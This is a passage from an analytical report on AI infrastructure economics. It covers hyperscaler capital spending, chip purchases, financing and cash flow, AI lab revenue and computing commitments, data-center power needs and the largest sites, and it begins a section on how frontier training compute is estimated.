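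None of these forecasts extends the recent trend to 2030. If the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure kept growing by 72% a year, it would rise from $770 billion in 2026 to about $6.7 trillion in 2030, 11 times its annual rate in early 2026. Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If this investment also rose 11-fold, it would equal about 15% of current US GDP.

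### Checking a forecast against gigawatts

Forecasters can also estimate capital expenditure by multiplying the gigawatts they expect developers to build by the cost per gigawatt. S&P Global (2026) puts the capital cost of a data center for inference at $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, as of September 2025. The first gigawatt in Broadcom's financing program for OpenAI and Anthropic, described earlier, involved $35 billion. Higher memory prices may explain part of the difference, and the two figures may also use different definitions of a gigawatt.

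Patel expected about 20 gigawatts of new capacity in the United States in 2026, which would cost $500 billion to $700 billion at $25 billion to $35 billion per gigawatt. Silicon Canals' estimate of $540 billion in AI spending by the four largest companies falls within this range, although those companies also build abroad and other companies build in the United States.

The same costs show how hard it would be to continue the 72% trend. If all $6.7 trillion went to AI, it would pay for 190 to 270 gigawatts in 2030, compared with Patel's EUV ceiling of 200 gigawatts for that year. Altman's goal of 52 gigawatts a year would cost $1.3 trillion to $1.8 trillion annually, around half of Dell'Oro's worldwide forecast.

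### From capex to chips

Converting capex to chips takes three shares and a price:

**H100e bought = capex × AI share × server share × accelerator share ÷ price per H100e**

Alphabet's spending breakdown is the best guide to the share of capex that goes to servers. The company said that servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and data centers the other 35%. FactSet similarly expects the five hyperscalers to spend about 60% of their 2026 capex, or $380 billion, on processors and servers, up from 43% in 2022.

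The accelerator share is the least certain input. Sandhu (2025), in *Hyperscalers lead global data center expansion*, reports Dell'Oro's estimate that accelerators made up roughly a third of all data-center capex. With an AI share of 75% and a server share of 65%, accelerators would have to make up about two-thirds of spending on AI servers and networking to match that estimate.

The next table applies these shares to the four largest companies in 2026, using the average chip price from the end of 2025.

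| Step | Value used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | Midpoint of guidance | $730 billion |
| AI share | 75% | $548 billion |
| Server and networking share | 65% | $356 billion |
| Accelerator share | Two-thirds | $237 billion |
| Price per H100e | $13,600 | 17.4 million H100e |

Dividing the whole $730 billion by the chip price would give 54 million H100e, more than three times as many.

Sales estimates suggest a figure somewhat higher than 17.4 million. If world sales grew 2.5× from about 13 million H100e in 2025, they would be around 32 million in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The same share of 2026 sales would be about 23 million H100e.

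The gap exists partly because the calculation leaves out Oracle's purchases. Falling prices explain more of it. If computing power per dollar improves 40% during 2026, the average price over the year is about $11,500 per H100e, and the same budget buys 20.6 million.

Another check uses the cost of data centers, which is $25 billion to $35 billion per gigawatt. At that cost, $548 billion of AI spending would pay for 16 to 22 gigawatts. Filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, those data centers would hold 19 million to 26 million H100e. This range includes the 23 million from sales estimates, so the accelerator share may be higher than two-thirds. Both methods assume that companies fill buildings in the year they pay for them, but when construction is growing fast, some of the money pays for buildings that will receive chips a year or more later.

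If accelerators took a third of the $3 trillion that Dell'Oro forecasts for 2030, spending on them would be $1 trillion. That would buy about 210 million H100e if price-performance improves 30% a year, or 130 million if it improves 15%. If accelerators took half, it would buy roughly 190 million to 315 million. Continuing the 2.5× sales trend would require about 1.3 billion. Even one of the highest spending forecasts therefore implies that growth in computing power will slow sharply before 2030, unless price-performance improves much faster than 30% a year.

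### Spending outside the four largest companies

Oracle is far smaller than the other hyperscalers but spends much more relative to its size. Its capex was 58% of its revenue in 2025, according to Compare the Cloud. Dell'Oro found that Oracle's data-center spending more than tripled that year as it built capacity for OpenAI's Stargate project. Oracle also relies heavily on rented buildings. According to FactSet, the leases Oracle has signed but not yet begun are worth almost three times its planned capex for fiscal 2027.

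Companies outside the top five owned 29% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, down from 37% in early 2024. Within this group, Dell'Oro forecasts that spending by AI developers and neoclouds (companies such as CoreWeave that specialize in renting out AI computing) will grow by nearly 60% a year. At that rate, it would increase about tenfold in five years.

Hyperscaler spending totals exclude SpaceX, which owns the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and has begun leasing capacity to other companies. They also exclude most sovereign AI projects, which governments sponsor to secure computing power at home. Dell'Oro names these projects as a driver of growth but has no separate category for them, so their purchases are probably spread among its other groups, including telecom companies and smaller clouds.

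China's largest technology companies spend much less than their American counterparts. Subtracting FactSet's figure of about $800 billion for the five US hyperscalers from TrendForce's total for nine companies leaves roughly $160 billion for ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in 2026. This is a rough estimate, because FactSet and TrendForce may define capex differently. Forecasters expect US spending to run far ahead of China's (Ramesh, 2026, *Wall Street expects US artificial intelligence spending to top $1 trillion*). The largest Chinese and US sites already differ widely in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

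## Whether the spending can be financed

A cloud company can pay for data centers out of operating cash flow, the money its business brings in before any investment. Free cash flow is what remains after cash capex. When it is negative, the company has to use its savings, borrow, sell shares, lease equipment that someone else has bought, or get financing from a supplier. All of these except savings depend on outside investors, who can lose confidence quickly.

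### When capex overtook cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' combined capex would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter. It fitted trends to figures in their filings from the second quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2026. Cash capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%.

The third-quarter results agree with the projection. Wang (王馨霖, 2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉*, lists free cash flow for the four largest companies.

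| Company | Epoch AI's projected crossover | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

The four companies together spent $26 billion more than they took in. Oracle, the fifth, was already spending more than it took in. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for the five largest technology companies.

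Alphabet and Meta crossed over earlier than projected, but one quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Alphabet's shortfall includes a $5.2 billion European Union fine and the cost of building an inventory of TPUs to sell. Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter, and Epoch AI found that adjusting for seasonal patterns delays the combined crossover by about a quarter.

Over a full year, the four companies still had positive free cash flow of $62 billion, down from the $209 billion that Platformonomics reports for a year earlier. Amazon's free cash flow fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, even though its operating cash flow rose 30%, according to The Next Web (2026). By September, its free cash flow was −$42.4 billion.

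All five hyperscalers remain profitable. A company spends cash when it buys a server, but the purchase reduces profit only gradually, as depreciation over the server's useful life.

How much outside money cloud companies need depends mostly on how fast capex grows from here. Suppose capex overtook operating cash flow when both were $800 billion a year. If Epoch AI's trends for the two continued, capex would exceed cash flow by about $380 billion after one year and $1.1 trillion after two. If capex instead grew 37%, the rate implied by Fitzgerald's forecast of $1 trillion for 2027, the gap after one year would be only about $110 billion.

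Analysts expect the gap to close before 2030. S&P Global Ratings forecasts negative cash flow for the five hyperscalers and SpaceX in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery by 2029. A recovery requires capex to grow more slowly than operating cash flow for at least a year or two. But Slok (2026), in *Consensus Just Revised Up Capex for Hyperscalers*, found that within a month analysts had raised their five-year forecasts of operating cash flow and raised their capex forecasts by more.

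### Where the outside money comes from

Hyperscalers issued about $20 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and $96 billion in 2025. The investor Tunguz expects $159 billion in 2026, which would cover the $110 billion gap above but less than half of the $380 billion gap. Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Meta is creating a new class of shares that it could sell without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. Meta isn't short of money, according to Phillips (2026) in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, and has more than $82 billion in cash and securities.

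Suppliers are taking on some of the risk too. One financing vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose far more than its profit on the chips.

Companies have also committed to spending that doesn't yet appear in their capex. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, which include inventory and energy as well as data-center equipment, and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not started. The purchase commitments alone equal more than five years of its operating cash flow at the third-quarter rate. They make Alphabet's spending over the next few years easier to predict but leave it less room to cut back if demand is weaker than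 expected.

### The revenue that $1 trillion a year requires

Suppose companies invest $1 trillion a year in AI data centers from 2026 to 2030, split as Alphabet splits its own spending, with 65% for servers and networking and 35% for buildings. Alphabet depreciates most of its servers over six years and its data centers over 7 to 40. The table uses 20 years for buildings. It also assumes:

- running costs of $40 billion a year, about half of it for electricity;
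- a return of 10% a year on half the purchase price, since the assets lose value steadily over their lives.

| Yearly cost of one year's investment | Six-year server life | Three-year server life |
|---|---|---|
| Server depreciation | $108 billion | $217 billion |
| Building depreciation | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| Running costs | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Return to investors | $50 billion | $50 billion |
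| Revenue needed | $216 billion | $325 billion |

By 2028, three years' worth of servers would be in service. They would need to bring in about $650 billion that year if they last six years, or $975 billion if they last three. In 2030 the requirement is roughly $1 trillion in both cases, because with a three-year life the servers from 2026 and 2027 would already have retired. The remaining three years' worth of servers would then have to bring in about as much as five years' worth would with a six-year life.

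The six-year chip life is an accounting assumption, and chips may stop being worth running sooner. If computing power per dollar improves 30% a year, a new chip will offer 2.2 times as much computing power per dollar after three years and 4.8 times as much after six. Owners will keep an old chip running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of power and upkeep. Rent is much more likely to stay above that cost in a shortage, when customers take whatever they can get, than in a glut.

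The $1 trillion is revenue from computing, whether a cloud company rents the computing out or uses it to earn more from advertising. A lab that rents computing also has to pay its staff, so its customers must pay it more than it spends on computing. Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). At that ratio, $1 trillion of computing would require about $2 trillion of AI sales if labs rented all of it.

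### What OpenAI and Anthropic can pay

The two labs' revenue came to about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Computing cost in the quarter | Less than $23.5 billion | Nearly $10 billion |
| Long-term computing plans | $856 billion | $895 billion, including other infrastructure |

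The upper limit for OpenAI is its total operating costs, which equal its revenue plus its operating loss. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners and OpenAI doesn't.

OpenAI's revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The company expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). It also expects to use up about 80% more cash in 2026 than it had previously forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

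OpenAI's plans allow a rough estimate of the revenue it must expect later in the decade. Its projected computing bill rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The July presentation also showed negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. If the computing bill covers the same years, revenue must cover at least the other $578 billion. OpenAI expects $140 billion of revenue in 2026 and 2027, so it would need about $146 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, even if it spent money on nothing but computing.

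Anthropic is closer to funding its spending from revenue, although its growth has slowed. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on computing capacity rented under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than long-term capacity.

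Anthropic has $895 billion in commitments, of which $69.8 billion falls due by September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Payments then average about $116 billion a year through 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments that the $895 billion excludes.

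Much of this spending is fixed because Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion as they deliver computing capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic's own customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

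Cloud companies depend on the two labs much more for future revenue than for current revenue. AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud took in $110 billion in the third quarter, about $39 billion more than a year earlier. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by roughly $8 billion (382%) over the same period, and up to $3.75 billion of that went to SpaceX. Anthropic therefore accounts for roughly a tenth to a fifth of the three clouds' growth.

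The labs' share of the backlog, meaning revenue that customers have contracted for but not yet paid, is far larger. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its commercial backlog, which has since grown to $677 billion. If OpenAI's share hasn't changed, OpenAI and Anthropic together make up about half of Microsoft's backlog. Oracle's backlog is $664 billion (Moadel, 2026, *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B*). In 2025, OpenAI agreed to a contract with Oracle reportedly worth about $300 billion.

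Investors already treat the cloud companies and OpenAI as linked. On October 8, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, below the figure of about $70 billion that had been circulating. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%, although the lower figure reflected a difference in definitions, not a loss of sales.

### The dispute over a bubble

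People who expect the spending to continue cite unmet demand for computing. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum reports. Cloud revenue is growing faster as capacity arrives. In the third quarter it rose 39% at AWS, 48% at Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Google Cloud's growth came partly from TPU systems, which Google now sells to other companies. These businesses also make money. AWS earned an operating profit of $17.8 billion on revenue of $46 billion, and Google Cloud's margin was 36%.

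Epoch AI's projection could also prove too pessimistic because AI revenue is rising and the projection doesn't model how the investment affects future cash flow. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI revenue had reached $37 billion a year and was growing 123%. Tunguz calculates that hyperscalers spend $12 on capacity for every dollar they earn from AI. That ratio implies AI revenue of about $48 billion for all five hyperscalers, which looks low beside Microsoft's figure. The ratio also compares spending on equipment that will work for years with a single year of revenue.

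The first reason to doubt that the spending can be financed is that much of the backlog comes from a few customers. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies and has given investors more time to join a $20 billion funding round. Anthropic's finances are much stronger. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit in September, then raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market debut, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A later report by Dina puts the amount raised above $100 billion.

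Critics also object to circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Amazon is investing up to $25 billion in Anthropic, which has committed more than $100 billion to AWS, according to InterCapital. Even if Anthropic spent all of Amazon's money on AWS, it would cover less than a quarter of the commitment. Most of the rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors, so the arrangement exaggerates demand but does not create most of it.

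Customers will keep paying for AI only if it makes them more productive, and national statistics don't yet show a clear productivity gain. There are also early signs that supply is catching up with demand. In December The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. This fits poorly with Hood's account of a shortage, though there could be a surplus of older servers and a shortage of the newest ones at the same time.

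Both sides can accept today's revenue figures and still disagree about 2028 to 2030. The labs' plans imply that in those years Anthropic would pay $116 billion a year for computing and OpenAI an average of $171 billion. Their combined payments, about $290 billion a year, are less than a third of the $1 trillion needed in 2030. Other cloud customers, advertising and the companies' own products would have to supply the rest.

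The table shows how much annual revenue the three largest clouds would add by late 2030, starting from the current $440 billion.

| Growth per year | Annual revenue in late 2030 | Increase since late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.9 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| 30% | $1.3 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 40% | $1.7 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

The optimistic case requires cloud sales to grow about 35% a year until 2030 if they alone are to justify spending $1 trillion a year. Amazon forecasts that AWS will grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Gains in advertising would lower the required growth rate, while cloud growth unrelated to AI would raise it. The pessimists could be right even if AI revenue keeps growing. Growth of 20% a year would leave about half of the required revenue missing, and lenders would probably notice the shortfall well before 2030.

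### Capex as a share of GDP

The four largest companies' planned capex for 2026 is about 2.3% of US GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion. If their capex reaches $1 trillion in 2027, it would be about 3% of GDP. If it reaches $1.5 trillion in 2030, as Dell'Oro thinks it could, it would be about 4%, assuming GDP grows 4.5% a year before adjusting for inflation. These percentages overstate the burden on the US economy, because the companies also build abroad.

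US telecom companies' capex peaked at a little over 1% of GDP in 2000. Britain's railway investment reached about 7% of GDP in 1847, and some estimates for American railroads in the late nineteenth century are around 6%, though statistics from that time are rough. AI investment is already larger than the telecom boom as a share of GDP, but well below the railway booms.

Railways and optical fiber lasted for decades, so later owners could profit from them after the first investors had lost their money. Servers bought in 2027 would reach the end of a six-year life in 2033, so demand would have much less time to catch up with capacity.

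US telecom companies cut their capex by about half within three years of the peak. If the four largest cloud companies did the same after spending $1 trillion in 2027, they would spend $500 billion in 2030. If a third of that went to accelerators and price-performance improved 30% a year, they would still buy about 35 million H100 equivalents, nearly three times what the world bought in 2025.

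## Data centers, electricity and the delay before chips run

Even when funding is available, an accelerator can't run until it is installed in a building with enough electricity. At the end of 2025, between a fifth and two-fifths of all the AI computing power ever sold was probably not yet running.

### From sale to operation

Nvidia sells many accelerators to server builders and may record the revenue at that point, before any cloud company has received them. The builder ships finished servers to a data center, where technicians connect them to power, cooling and the network and then test them. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that a server started earning money about three months after delivery. By late 2025 this took only weeks, according to Epoch AI, but neither figure includes the time the builder takes to produce the server.

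A delay of one or two quarters cuts the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 to about 16 or 12 million in operation, the amounts sold by the end of September and June. The difference is large because the stock tripled that year. If the stock grows by a factor g each year, then:

**share of chips running = 1 ÷ g^(lag in years)**

If the supplied computing capacity triples each year, 76% of it is running when the delay is one quarter and 58% when it is two. If growth slows to 1.5× a year by 2030, those shares rise to 90% and 82%. The delay will matter less than it did in 2025, provided buildings and power connections keep up.

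Data centers take much longer to build than the servers inside them. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that they take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If satellite images show no cooling or power equipment by then, it assumes a later date. xAI got its Colossus 1 site running in 122 days, but it started with an existing factory building.

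### How much electricity the chips need

A data center needs more than twice as much power as its accelerators draw:

**facility power = chip power × server overhead × other IT overhead × cooling overhead**

Epoch AI takes the server and IT overheads from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. For the cooling overhead, it averages figures from the Uptime Institute, a data-center research group, and SemiAnalysis. For one million B300s, the calculation is:

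1. The chips draw 1,400 watts each, or 1.4 GW.
2. Processors, memory and links inside the servers multiply this by 1.53, to 2.1 GW.
3. Network switches and other computing equipment multiply it by 1.14, to 2.4 GW of IT power.
4. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by 1.4, to 3.4 GW for the whole facility.

Epoch AI uses 1.2 in the last step for hyperscalers because their cooling is more efficient, and gets 2.9 GW. The next table applies the first set of overheads to a million of each chip.

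| Chip | Chips alone | IT power | Whole facility | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 0.5 GW | 0.9 GW | 1.2 GW | 0.7 million H100e |
| B200 | 1.2 GW | 2.1 GW | 2.9 GW | 2.5 million |
| B300 | 1.4 GW | 2.4 GW | 3.4 GW | 2.5 million |
| Rubin | 1.8–2.3 GW | 3.1–4.0 GW | 4.4–5.6 GW | 8.8 million |

A gigawatt of Rubin chips provides more than twice as many H100 equivalents (H100e) as a gigawatt of B300s, but at most about a quarter more computing power in 16-bit arithmetic.

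We can check the formula against OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Each of its eight buildings holds 50,000 Blackwells, which should need about 147 MW according to the formula. Epoch AI compared six estimates of each building's power, based on evidence such as substations, cooling units and gas turbines. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### Power forecasts for 2030

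Some forecasters give capacity in gigawatts (GW), while others give annual electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh). A steady load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year.

A 2025 forecast by Epoch AI and the utility research group EPRI put US AI power capacity at more than 50 GW by 2030, up from about 5 GW, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 100 GW if the trend continues. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that all US data centers, including those that don't run AI, will use 649 TWh of electricity, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

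The International Energy Agency (IEA) forecast in 2025 that data centers worldwide would use more than 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centers will triple by 2030.

The chip forecasts in earlier sections imply far more power than most of these power forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load. The 7 million H100e sold before 2025 probably account for about 12 GW of that, so 2025 added roughly 18 GW. Power per dollar of chips has stayed roughly constant, so future additions should grow about as fast as chip spending. The table assumes that no chips are retired and that the United States keeps the 72% share it has had since 2022.

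| Growth in chip spending per year | World power added in 2030 | World total, end of 2030 | US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 GW | 120 GW | 86 GW |
| 30% | 67 GW | 240 GW | 175 GW |
| 57% | 170 GW | 450 GW | 325 GW |

Dell'Oro's forecast of data-center capex is close to the 30% case, and the 57% case extends TSMC's forecast by one year. Ostrovsky's forecast of 100 GW fits only if chip spending grows very slowly. US capacity would grow 36% a year, from about 22 GW at the end of 2025 to 100 GW five years later, although she reports that data-center power needs have been doubling annually. The tripling that the IEA forecasts is what would happen if chip spending stopped growing in 2025 and owners retired every chip after five years. If TSMC's forecast is even roughly right, Ostrovsky's and the IEA's are much too low.

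Smith and colleagues also start from chip shipments, but they assume that most AI servers are idle much of the time. They expect inference servers to average 20% utilization by 2030, so a server with four accelerators averages just over 2 kilowatts across the year. They also assume that data centers use half of their grid connections on average, which gives 148 GW of connections for all US data centers. The server's share of that is a little over 4 kilowatts before cooling, but four B300s alone can draw 5.6 kilowatts. That share would be enough only if few servers were busy at once. Epoch AI's *Data centers* estimates average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity, so 148 GW is probably too low for the chips in the forecast.

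Epoch AI's database covers 99 sites with 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch AI estimates these sites hold 46% of the world's working AI computing power. If the other sites are equally efficient, about 44 GW was in place worldwide in late 2026. The uncertainty in the 46% figure alone gives a range of 26 to 68 GW.

### Whether chips or power run short first

None of the sources ranks chips against power for every year to 2030, but most of them say which shortage they expect to matter.

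| Period | Source | Tightest limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | Smith and colleagues, citing the research firm IDC | Chips, because of the supply of dies |
| 2026–2027 | SemiAnalysis | Chips, because of 3 nm wafers and memory |
| 2026 | Ostrovsky | Grid connections, which on-site gas can replace |
| By 2027 | IEA | Strain on transformers and power electronics, with no ranking against chips |
| 2028–2030 | Patel | Chips, because of EUV machines |
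| To 2030 | Ostrovsky | US power supply probably keeps up |

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the power density of AI server racks rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and projects another fourfold rise by 2027.

The best reason to expect power to keep up is that electricity costs little compared with chips. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a B300 and its share of the facility use about $3,000 of electricity a year at full load, while the chip costs $42,000. Paying twice the usual price for power is still better than leaving the chip in a warehouse. At least three of the seven US Stargate sites will use on-site gas plants to avoid long waits for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Ostrovsky adds that the existing grid could supply another 76 GW if data centers partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption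 by 0.25%.

These arguments are convincing for 100 GW but much weaker for the 325 GW that TSMC's forecast implies, which is more than twice the average power US industry used in 2025. Through 2027, chips are more likely than power to be the limit. After that, the faster chip production grows, the more likely power is to become the limit.

### The largest data centers

The record for computing power at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year, according to Epoch AI. The growth rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× when Epoch varied the data to reflect errors in its estimates. The record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch's *AI energy use*. Together, these trends imply that computing per watt at the largest sites has improved by about 43% a year.

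SpaceX's Colossus 2 now holds the record, with 1.48 million H100e and 1.25 GW of IT power, almost exactly on the trend. The table compares what Epoch AI projected in June 2026 with what it listed in late November.

| Site | June projection | Late November |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million H100e by July | 1.48 million |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million by November | 1.02 million |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 0.82 million by late June | 0.82 million |
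| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million by October | 0.77 million |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 0.74 million by mid-June | 0.77 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 0.99 million by mid-November | Not among the five largest |

Prometheus had hardly grown since May, when it had 0.76 million H100 equivalents. Cedar Rapids was at most a few weeks late, well within the usual three-month error in Epoch AI's dates for record-setting sites.

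In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projected 2.0 million H100 equivalents at Google's Goodnight site in October 2027, 3.5 million at Cedar Rapids in November and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. Hyperion would still be about 30% below the trend line, which reaches about 5 million by then, although Epoch AI calls this a return to trend.

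Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin is the largest planned site by IT power, with 2.3 GW in 2028, followed by New Carlisle with 1.9 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

### Training across several sites

The largest training runs will probably need 4 to 16 GW in 2030, according to Epoch AI. Each would fill roughly two to seven sites as large as Fairwater Wisconsin. The largest US power plant generates about 7 GW, so no single US plant could supply a run at the upper end.

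Developers can split a training run across sites by giving each site a full copy of the model and different training data. After each batch, the sites exchange and combine their calculated changes to the model's parameters. This works well when the exchange takes much less time than the calculation. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, a site has to send about 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 trillion bits per second needs 1.6 seconds, which is about 5% of the processing time for a 30-second batch but 80% for a two-second batch. Developers can reduce this share by using larger batches or exchanging changes less often, but beyond some point the model learns less from each operation.

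Chips that share one copy of a model exchange data far more often than chips that hold different copies, so they need to stay at one site. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. It says that training across campuses is still uncommon and has happened only below the frontier.

### Whether larger projects slow growth

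In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in computing power would slow because larger projects take longer. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying them takes about half a year. A very large data center or power plant takes two to three years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. Longer projects also lengthen the time between rounds of investment, because investors want to see what one round earns before they pay for the next.

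If every project took two years, capacity would arrive two years late but grow at the same rate. Growth slows only if the delay keeps getting longer. At 2.2× a year, the rate Epoch AI used for OpenAI, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. Adding a year to each tenfold increase would cut growth to 1.8× a year and move a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2032. Epoch AI projects 2035 because it lets the delays accumulate, so the date depends heavily on how the delays add up.

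OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed contracts that run for years, so they are committing to later rounds of spending before seeing the results of earlier ones. Large sites open one building at a time, so a developer can earn money from the first buildings while the rest are under construction.

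A data center can be delayed even after construction looks finished, as happened in Abilene. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI reported that 0.6 GW was operating there, or four of the eight buildings. Less than a week later, an Oracle post implied that only about 0.3 GW was. Epoch AI moved the date for 0.6 GW to late May, at least five weeks later than its first estimate. OpenAI also dropped a planned expansion of the site, and Microsoft took over the adjacent project. But the original eight buildings were running by November, within the year that their developer, Crusoe, had planned.

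## Projected computing needs of frontier training

Developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used to train their best models, so forecasts of training demand start from outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, describes three ways to make these estimates.

If Epoch AI knows the hardware and the training time, it estimates training compute with the formula from the first section. OpenAI said it trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for about 2,500 V100-days. A V100 chip can perform 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At an assumed utilization of 30%, that comes to 8.1e21 FLOP.

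If the developer has published the model's size and training data, Epoch AI counts operations instead:

**training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data**

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, run the token through the model, and about four more work out how to adjust the parameters. Epoch AI prefers to estimate training compute this way because it doesn't require a guess about hardware utilization. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 3.8e25 FLOP, the formula implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the formula counts only those.

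If neither is known, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves relating scores to compute for models where both are known, then uses them to find the compute that matches the new model's scores. To find Chinese models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for those that outscored Yi Lightning and Llama-3 70B, which were trained with slightly less than that. This method can overestimate compute when a model scores well because of better design rather than a larger training run.

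Epoch AI is 90% confident that its best estimates of training compute are within a factor of 3 of the true value, and its most speculative ones within a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is in the speculative group because the evidence about the model's hardware is secondhand. A 31-fold error equals more than two years of growth in training compute.

### The trend and the largest known run

Researchers estimate the growth rate by plotting the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fitting a straight line. The result depends on which models they include. In May 2024, Epoch AI looked at models that were among the ten largest when released and found growth of 5.3× per year since 2010, but with a slowdown around 2018 to 4.2× per year (90% interval 3.6× to 4.9×). The slowdown figures exclude two Go-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute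 to simulate games. Including them lowers the later rate to 3.3×.

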